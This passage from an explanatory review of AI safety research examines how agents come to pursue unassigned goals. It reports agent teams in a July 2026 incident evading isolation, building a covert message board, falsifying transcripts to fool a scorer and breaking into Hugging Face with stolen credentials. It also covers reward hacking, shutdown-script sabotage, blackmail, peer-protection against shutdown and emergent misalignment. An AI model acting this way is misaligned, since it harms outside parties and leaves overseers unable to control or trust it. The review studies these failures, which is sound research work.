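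The transcripts suggest that the problem in the sepsis program went unfixed because each agent in the team had only its own part to write. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. Someone who saw only the finished program might instead infer that the team had formed a goal of saving money.

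That calculation may overstate how much the behaviours explain, because the language model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The interventions are better evidence. Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with a written safety specification, brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. Having agents review one another's work did not do so reliably.

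*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios. In one environment, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 that could exchange messages completed work worth 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent.

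Some of this behavior resembles that of robot A at the charger. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Their assigned goal was to get their own users' jobs done, so taking budget from others may have been a means to that goal. But runs with this interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it, so it was not clearly selfish. Many other agents did nothing. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

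A communication failure can also look like disregard for others. When one user in a group food order or trip booking made a special request, teams honoured it about half as often as the single agent did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its context before checkout in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request was then honoured in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the rule.

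The single agent differs from the team in two ways. It serves every user, and it reads all the requests in one place. Testing a team whose members all served every user would separate the two effects. One result suggests that having each agent serve a different user wasn't the main problem with the computing budget. When the researchers added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four or eight did better than the single agent, even though each user still had a separate agent.

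### Copying an act and adopting a goal

Suppose robot B reads A's log and parks across the charger's contacts. B may only be copying what A did. If B has adopted A's goal, it should also find another way to keep the charger when the firm moves it, continue after the log is gone, and give up some deliveries to keep the charger.

Vaid's experiments partly test this. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheating agent wrote its own code rather than just pasting it. But passing the tests was close to the job the agents already had, and little of the effect remained without the earlier conversation. This looks more like learning a method, and perhaps assuming it was allowed, than acquiring a new goal. The naming game can't distinguish learning a method from acquiring a goal, because its agents can only pick a letter.

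In one version of the trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, agents had instructions to cut emissions for a while and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini failed to switch back, and stronger models then continued from its record. Most of them named the correct goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. An agent that had adopted the emissions goal would have put the new money into low-emission shares too. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of the same simulation, attributes such drift mainly to agents continuing a pattern in the preceding text.

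Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, came closest to testing adoption. In a team of six coding agents, they gave one agent ideas that would lead it to pass them on, such as a devotion to whales. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the other agents wrote software for translating whale sounds and planned to contact researchers, but couldn't because they had no email.

In another set-up, agents talked in pairs, then lost the conversation and kept only their files. The researchers then asked them questions designed to bring out the planted idea. Some questions named the idea openly, but one only asked for tips on shutting down some outdated AI agents. An agent that had adopted the cause of AI welfare declined to give any. Copying alone does not explain this, because the agent acted on the cause in a new situation after losing the conversation that had introduced it.

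Here too, the goal was in the agents' files more than in the model. When Papadopoulos and colleagues planted instructions to carry out an action and pass it on, agents that saved them in the file loaded into their own prompt infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved them elsewhere did so only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought up the subject. An agent that writes a goal into its standing instructions will later read it as an assignment, although no person assigned it. Agents with a task to do were less susceptible than idle ones, and a short warning in the prompt stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers had also selected these ideas over many generations for their ability to spread. When they examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

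## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents separate tasks and meant to keep them apart, but in July 2026 they found one another on a shared system and organised themselves. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted the first cheat or idea among these agents, whereas researchers did so in most of the experiments on how cheats and ideas spread.

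Each agent's task was one of the 898 exercises in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An exercise gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

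OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July, intending to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents that joined the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Some had enough computing budget to work for days.

Many of the agents could not have solved their exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the organisation formed mainly among agents that were stuck.

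### From a request for help to a hierarchy

The agents had no official way to send messages, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible noticed that it could create folders in this store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

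Agents had used the store as a message board before, leaving notes there during training since May. In early July their traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased all the messages. The next agents had a new board running within about a day of starting work. They created two, because the founder of the main board did not know that others had started one a few hours earlier. These agents could not have copied the idea from the old messages, so it must have come from the models' training, the situation, or both.

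The next morning, another agent found the board. It had been assigned the same exercise as the founder but had a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and this successor became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often gave parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents looked for security flaws, some searched for credentials, and others concentrated on communication.

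The agents also developed rules. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to leave a shared resource alone, and used VETO to block a proposal. One agent that wanted to replace a teammate's missing file announced a countdown and went ahead when no one objected. The teammate later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

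Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Nobody used the first agent's mailbox, but other agents adopted the second agent's idea, and a later agent noted in its reasoning that it was following a new convention. The coordination often failed, though, with agents overwriting one another's files and ignoring requests to pause.

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the agents to people after a disaster, who lose their usual channels, gather on whatever channel still works and improvise norms there. The comparison describes the events well but doesn't explain why the agents behaved this way. A model could have learned this pattern from human writing or from working with other agents in training, or worked out during the run that cooperation would help.

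### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the intrusion went into trying to get past one. Some agents found ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and about 7% did so, in small tests.

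Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for details of the scorer. They used previously unknown security flaws and credentials they had found on the public internet. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, some only briefly.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts of the motive. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted to cheat using solutions they had inferred were stored there. Wijk and colleagues found that agents most often joined because they were curious about the scorer. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag. These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because Hugging Face could see what the agents took but not their written reasoning.

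Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many of these were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The investigators caught several errors in the model's work and noticed that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

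The investigators had these AI agents label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
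| Resetting the program in their exercise | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. When the AI chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though these two categories were often hard to tell apart. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. All 100 agents joined a few hours after the first major breakthrough, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the attack.

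The choice of transcripts could also have biased the findings. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied a larger set, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages from the board at random and linked 99 of them to agents in their collection, so the collection covers nearly all the board's activity.

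The collection still leaves out agents that never found the board. If OpenAI spread the exercises evenly, thousands of agents must have had one of the 198 unsolved exercises without joining. Some probably stopped too soon, since OpenAI found that agents that used more reasoning were more likely to take part. An impossible exercise therefore made joining more likely but was not enough by itself.

### Agents that risked their own result

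The agents helped one another in ways that are hard to explain as cheating on their own exercises. Some experiments could help the group only if an agent risked its own result. For example, several agents left behind programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers. A fault in such a program could make the agent that left it fail, and that agent's run would be over before it could use the report. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left.

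One agent agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its exercise, then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. It seems to have gone ahead. In another case, an agent with a very large budget left worried about giving up its chance to pass. After others pressed it, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

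That reasoning makes the sacrifice less impressive. Many volunteers had already seen the flag that the board had worked out for their exercise, and they believed the scorer would fail them for it. They were wrong, and could have passed by submitting the flag. But their goals should be judged by what they believed, and they thought they were giving up very little.

The agent that had first suggested leaving programs behind had more to lose. It deleted its own a few minutes before submitting, because it judged that the others would learn too little to justify the risk to its result.

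Still, having little to lose does not explain why an agent would spend its remaining time helping others. Agents usually shared discoveries freely, even when doing so did not clearly help their own exercises. The investigators noticed no free-riding and found only a few explicit exchanges of favours. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who did not take part in the investigation, told Gizmodo (*How groupthink, altruism and peer pressure led OpenAI models*) that he would not have expected this from agents a year earlier.

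### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that read about the attack on the board and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and kept away from them. A different agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

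Such restraint was rare. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators give a total for refusals. The finding that more than 90% joined covers only agents that had already spent hours on the board. Agents that objected to the whole enterprise would probably have left sooner, so refusals may have been more common than that finding suggests.

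The agents also asked one another for permission. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a system the agents had broken into, and asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Only three to six agents in the whole collection considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none of them alerted anyone. Some saw no way to do so, and at least one decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

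The refusals are evidence against a fixed drive to serve the group, because the agents that refused ran on the same two models and could read the same board.

### Sorting the goals

Most of what the agents pursued was instrumental. They sought credentials, internet access and information about the scorer in order to pass the exercise. Agents with many different exercises sought the same things, as Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence would predict. But the exercises were all of one kind, and most of the agents faced the same obstacle, so this is weak evidence that agents with very different goals would also seek the same things.

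OpenAI had told the agents to obtain the flag through a particular flaw, but they instead tried to get a passing score by any means. An agent can make that substitution alone, just as some of Vaid's agents cheated before they had seen any others do so.

The main coordinator treated the intrusion as a means to an end. It sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the exercises, as it hoped. When they found no connection, it seems to have stopped pursuing the intrusion, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Other agents were less clear about their purpose. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines reasoned that the records there might contain something new even if everything else failed. This could be a sensible gamble by an agent that was stuck, or a habit of seeking access whether or not it was useful.

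Some goals came from other agents. A quarter of the 100 agents were following an assignment when they joined. OpenAI also describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

OpenAI calls this pattern "agents adopting goals from one another", which may overstate what happened. The agent accepted an instruction from another agent that had no authority to give it. An agent that had adopted the goal would have continued without waiting for permission.

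The search for a general way to fool the scorer is the best candidate for a group-level goal. Nobody had assigned it, yet hundreds of agents worked on it. They pursued several approaches at once and shifted their effort when a new one looked promising. The search continued as agents came and went. The founder passed its notes to a successor, and the main coordinator later revived the programs that reported on the scorer after other agents had largely abandoned them. The group's behaviour was goal-directed in the sense used here, because the goal predicts it well and the group changed its approach when something blocked it.

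In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among language-model agents. The OpenAI case differs from their termite example because most of the agents had the group's goal themselves. Many individually wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, and each could expect to benefit if the group succeeded.

A few agents went further and did work for the collective that had no clear use for their own exercise. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This work could still have been partly self-interested, since an agent with an impossible exercise might hope that a stronger group would find a solution for it. That hope cannot explain why agents helped others when their own runs were about to end. Those agents are the clearest evidence of concern for the group, though some may simply have been obeying a coordinator.

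### OpenAI's account of the origins

The outside investigators and OpenAI agreed on a set of questions that did not cover training, so only OpenAI has given a detailed account of how training contributed. It identifies four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as the run went on.

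OpenAI had also trained the internal model to persist and to work with other agents. In this kind of training, an agent can hand parts of a task to others and communicate with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the habit then generalised to settings without the tool. Typically, an agent left a file in a shared system, often as a note to itself, and other agents found it and realised they could communicate there. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file.

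Training then reinforced such exchanges, according to OpenAI's technical report. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level during the run OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the internal model while the earlier message board existed.

If this account is right, the board of July 2026 came from trained behaviour. Training had accidentally rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and they did so again when they got stuck.

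The evidence that this communication increased is stronger than the evidence about its cause. Reinforcement would produce such an increase, but so would the model generally getting better at exploring its surroundings. OpenAI does not report a comparison with a similar model that had no multi-agent training. The software and instructions around the model also affected how agents behaved. In later tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises.

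*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* points out that reward hacking also does not explain why an agent would give up its own chance of a reward. The post suggests that OpenAI may have trained agents in groups and rewarded them for the group's result, so an agent could benefit from lowering its own score to raise the total. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained the model to collaborate, but it had some details of the training removed from the outside investigators' report, which makes the idea hard to check.

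*Liquid intelligence* discusses an explanation that does not require such training. In public goods games, each player can pay into a pot that benefits everybody. Models cooperate more in these games when they know they are playing against copies of themselves, and the post reports finding the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the agents on the board ran on a single model, so they may have cooperated for this reason.

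The AI Village, where agents built on several companies' models work alongside one another, is a loose comparison. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that agents there often drift from their stated goals, but that nobody has seen them do so to pursue instrumental goals for a collective. It adds that a closer look at the data might still turn up such cases. Besides its mixture of models, the AI Village differs from OpenAI's test in many other ways, so even if the contrast is real, the mixture may not explain it.

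In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models in a simplified copy of OpenAI's environment. Each run had one real agent, and a program left notes that appeared to come from others. The models seldom asked these other agents for help, but did so much more often when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but actually training a model to collaborate might have a different effect from telling it that it has been trained to.

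Another of their tests gave agents an impossible security exercise and a board with notes from agents looking for internet access. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, mentioned other agents in its reasoning only 2% of the time, even after seeing obvious signs of them. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92% of the time and often went on to share what it had found. Both models faced the same situation, so the difference probably came from their training, but the experiment can't show which part.

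## Tracing a behaviour to training, prompt or situation

Finished models such as GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to identify the cause of a behaviour. Researchers have to change one possible cause and hold the others constant. They can replace one of the other agents with a human, test copies of one model saved at successive stages of training, or change the text the model is trained on.

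### A replication of peer-preservation

The independent replication of the study in which models protected other agents from shutdown included several such comparisons. The team first reran the original scenarios on five of the eight original models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. In most scenarios, models again protected good peers more than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off. Two sets of 50 runs can easily differ by ten points by chance, so the replication is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

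The team then replaced the peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score, and kept the trust history the same. To check that the agents had noticed the change, another model read their reports and identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of runs. The four models in this test protected humans about as much as AI peers.

This counts against a special loyalty among AI systems as the main cause. A general reluctance to harm a good colleague would explain the result better, and a model could learn that from human writing about workplaces, without any stories about AI. However, the version with a human colleague only makes sense for scenarios about scoring, since nobody can copy an employee to another server. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest extra loyalty to AI.

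The next test covered five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Larger models tended to protect their peers less often, though the decline was uneven. If protecting a peer required working out a clever strategy, larger models should do it more often, so the trend counts against that explanation within this model family.

But much of what the team counted as protection in the small models may have been error. An agent that makes mistakes in a file transfer will sometimes copy weights it should have left behind, regardless of what it has read about the peer. The smallest model often failed to look up its history with the peer, and adding a one-sentence reminder raised the share of runs in which it did from about 46% to 99%. Across the family, models only sometimes gave better peers more protection.

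The effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, depended on the model. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3. So neither too much reasoning nor too little explains the behaviour in general. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and gave a justification for going ahead, according to the language model that labelled them. Inattention therefore doesn't explain its misbehaviour. But the justification may not have been the real cause, since written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

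The last comparison followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its post-training. Its developers publish copies from several stages, so the team could test it after fine-tuning on example answers, after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers), and in its finished form. The rates of four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 at these three stages. From the first stage to the last, the rate of copying the peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of complying less when unwatched rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

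The earliest copy the team tested already showed the misconduct, so later post-training didn't create it in this model. The team suggests that a single underlying tendency changed form. But the steady total also fits two unrelated changes that happened to cancel out, with one kind of misconduct becoming rarer and another more common.

The test also can't show whether the earliest copy's misconduct came from pretraining or from the fine-tuning that followed. The base model, which has only been pretrained, can't use tools, so it can't perform any of the acts the team counted.

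### Changing what a model reads about AI

A base model can still answer questions, so Tice and colleagues could test the effect of pretraining directly. Filtering discussion of AI out of the training text lowered the share of bad choices. They also used language models to generate about 15 million news articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly. They added the good examples to one model's training text and the bad examples to another's. The examples made up about 1% of the text in each case.

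| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more important because it covers questions that no document had been written to match. The researchers wrote the documents to fit the other questions, so a model could do well on those by recalling something close to the answer. The good examples also changed answers to the unmatched questions, while the bad examples made no difference. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains enough examples of machines misbehaving that a few more have little effect.

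These models then went through identical fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the good examples. So pretraining can affect behaviour even after later training. Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs was also better behaved than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks, which matters a great deal for agents.

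The good examples reduced the behaviour, as the stories reduced Claude's blackmail, but this reveals little about what caused it. The filtering experiment is better evidence because it removes the suspected cause.

Training that stops a behaviour in a test can also hide its cause. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of transcripts in which it resisted temptations much like those in the test, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included Claude's ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

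### Reinforcement learning, stage by stage

In 2025, He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They compared models trained in different ways using InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks they built on evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. But models from different developers also differ in size, data and safety training, so a gap in their results can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

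*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* avoids this problem by giving the same 76 tasks to 16 saved copies of one model, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B. These are some of the results:

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
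| Finished model | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came during DPO, before reinforcement learning started. Further reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to well below its starting point. The rate also fell overall in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though nobody tested that model's intermediate stages.

A tester comparing only the copies from before reinforcement learning and from step 200 would have concluded that reinforcement learning encourages instrumental reasoning, while comparing only the first and last copies would have led to the opposite conclusion. Neither conclusion would generalise far, because the training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and gathering resources or avoiding shutdown is little help with those. OpenAI's training runs differed in that they rewarded agents for getting around restrictions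 on long tasks.

The curve also depends on one judge, GPT-4o, and scores from a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, don't support the rise and fall. The two judges agreed on 69% of responses on average and on 88% for the finished model. But the average gap between their scores was 0.303 for the first copy and 0.224 for the last, exactly GPT-4o's own average scores. The other stages come very close to the same pattern, which implies that Gemini scored nearly every response at about zero. Either Gemini detected almost no instrumental reasoning at any stage or something went wrong with its scoring.

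Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a habit learned in an earlier stage of training. *Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to cheat on a task when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating. The habit resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task. Someone who tested the models only before and after reinforcement learning would have attributed the cheating to the wrong stage, or at least to only one of the two.

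### Insecure code and malicious advice

Researchers know exactly what caused one surprising change in behaviour because they introduced the cause themselves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

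In a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misconduct disappeared. The code alone was therefore not enough to produce it. The apparent intentions of whoever wrote the examples seem to have mattered.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers an explanation for why training a model on code with unrequested flaws can make it malicious in general. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write such code, so training on it shifts the assistant towards malice. The loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in models that never had safety training.

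Nadaf looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in its activations formed a similar pattern across medicine, finance, sport and code. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout harmful fine-tuning, broad misconduct fell from 27.7% of answers to none. Blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing, and adding the reckless pattern to the original model produced misconduct in up to 45.4% of answers.

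This is strong evidence that the pattern matters, but blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the model had nothing to generalise. Nadaf also extracted the pattern from a model that had already been through post-training, so it is unclear whether pretraining produced it. Betley and colleagues' control result did not hold for this smaller model, which misbehaved at least as often after training on the "educational" code (4.5–8.0%) as after training on the ordinary insecure code (1.8–5.2%).

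Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such patterns to their source text. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misconduct, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did. Villainous subject matter was therefore not sufficient, and the form or phrasing of the examples also mattered. The stories could still have contributed to the original features, because the search used a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data and fine-tuning on a text differs from pretraining on it.

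How far a habit spreads also depends on the role in which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models to cheat while playing a character called Competitor. The cheating at first stayed largely within that role, with a gap of 34.6 points on the paper's measure of narrowness. When the researchers first trained the model to respond as Competitor the way it normally responds, the gap was only 2.0 points. A habit that a delivery robot learns in a simulated warehouse might similarly stay there or carry over to other work, depending on how closely the simulated role resembles its usual one.

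### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a process less artificial than writing bad examples into the training data could also produce misconduct. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests.

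*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes two further findings from that study. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character, the broader misconduct disappeared. The reward for cheating therefore doesn't explain the sabotage by itself. The model's existing associations with cheating seem to have determined how far its misconduct spread beyond cheating.

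Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They also trained comparison models the same way but with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Cheating was easy to produce, but broader misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, where a model could frame a colleague, two runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in their random starting conditions framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. The comparison model for Olmo-7B had also become somewhat more prone to misconduct, so cheating may not explain all of the misconduct in those runs.

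They also found that exposure to documents about cheating increased misconduct in two of their four models, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. In a pipeline like this, some of the misconduct later attributed to the reward could come from the documents.

Another team left the documents out and used only reinforcement learning, with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Both models learned a wide range of cheats and used some of them on unfamiliar tasks. Yet they showed almost no new misconduct on the tests from Anthropic's study, even after further training under a prompt that called cheating a clear sign of a misaligned model. Fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned. The team's best guess is that reinforcement learning had taught the models specific tricks without changing their character. Too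 little training or too narrow a range of tasks could also explain the result.

### Whether generalisation counts as emergence

Behaviours called "emergent" may just be effects of training that nobody has traced yet. The best example is emergent misalignment, which researchers can produce with a few thousand training examples and prevent by changing how they present them. It may also be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before the harmful fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If unassigned goals generally come from training in this way, the remedy is to find the responsible training and change it.

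This reading is risky because people can attribute almost any behaviour to training after the fact. In the discussion beneath *The persona selection model*, a critic pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. The critic argued that if the fine-tuned models had stayed decent, supporters would have counted that as a success for the theory too. A defender replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and cited an experiment in which training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. The critic accepted that this was harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance. That seems fair, since a developer can't use an explanation that only works after the fact to decide which goal to look for next.

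On the opposing reading, a goal can be new even if every ability behind it came from training. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that self-preservation follows from having a goal, tools and some awareness of the situation, even without a drive to survive. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly attributes cheating to capable models pursuing imperfect measures of success, rather than to particular training choices. If so, a developer who searched the training data for the source of a goal might find only examples that taught the model to plan, and removing those would also remove the model's usefulness. A new situation could then produce a goal that is new in the sense that matters for safety, because no inspection of the training would have predicted it.

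But Chin's own evidence shows that the situation alone does not explain the behaviour. In early shutdown tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow a shutdown, and in seven of 100 when it was. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied under the same conditions. They could presumably work out as well as o3 that a shutdown would stop the task, so the models probably differed in whether they acted on that knowledge. Chin attributes such differences between companies' models to training choices. An agent might therefore need specific training to keep it from pursuing a goal that it derived without such training. Kutasov and colleagues blamed Claude's blackmail on a gap in safety training, which fits this account.

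A derived goal could also turn into a trained one. In a scenario quoted in the discussion of *The persona selection model*, an agent gathers resources because they help it serve its users. Training rewards the results, and the agent gradually stops reasoning about why it wants the resources and comes to pursue them for their own sake. No experiment described here has shown this, but if it happened, the same behaviour would have different causes at different stages of training. Anthropic also leaves open whether post-training gives models goals that don't belong to any simulated character.

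Leaving out the suspected training and checking whether the behaviour persists would settle more than debating what to call it. By that standard, emergent misalignment was trained in, though nobody intended it to be so broad. The evidence leans towards peer-preservation being learned from text or early fine-tuning, since it extends to humans and did not increase with model size in the one family tested. No one has yet shown that a capable agent still protects its peers after the likely sources of that behaviour are removed from its training.

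## How to design a test for untrained goals

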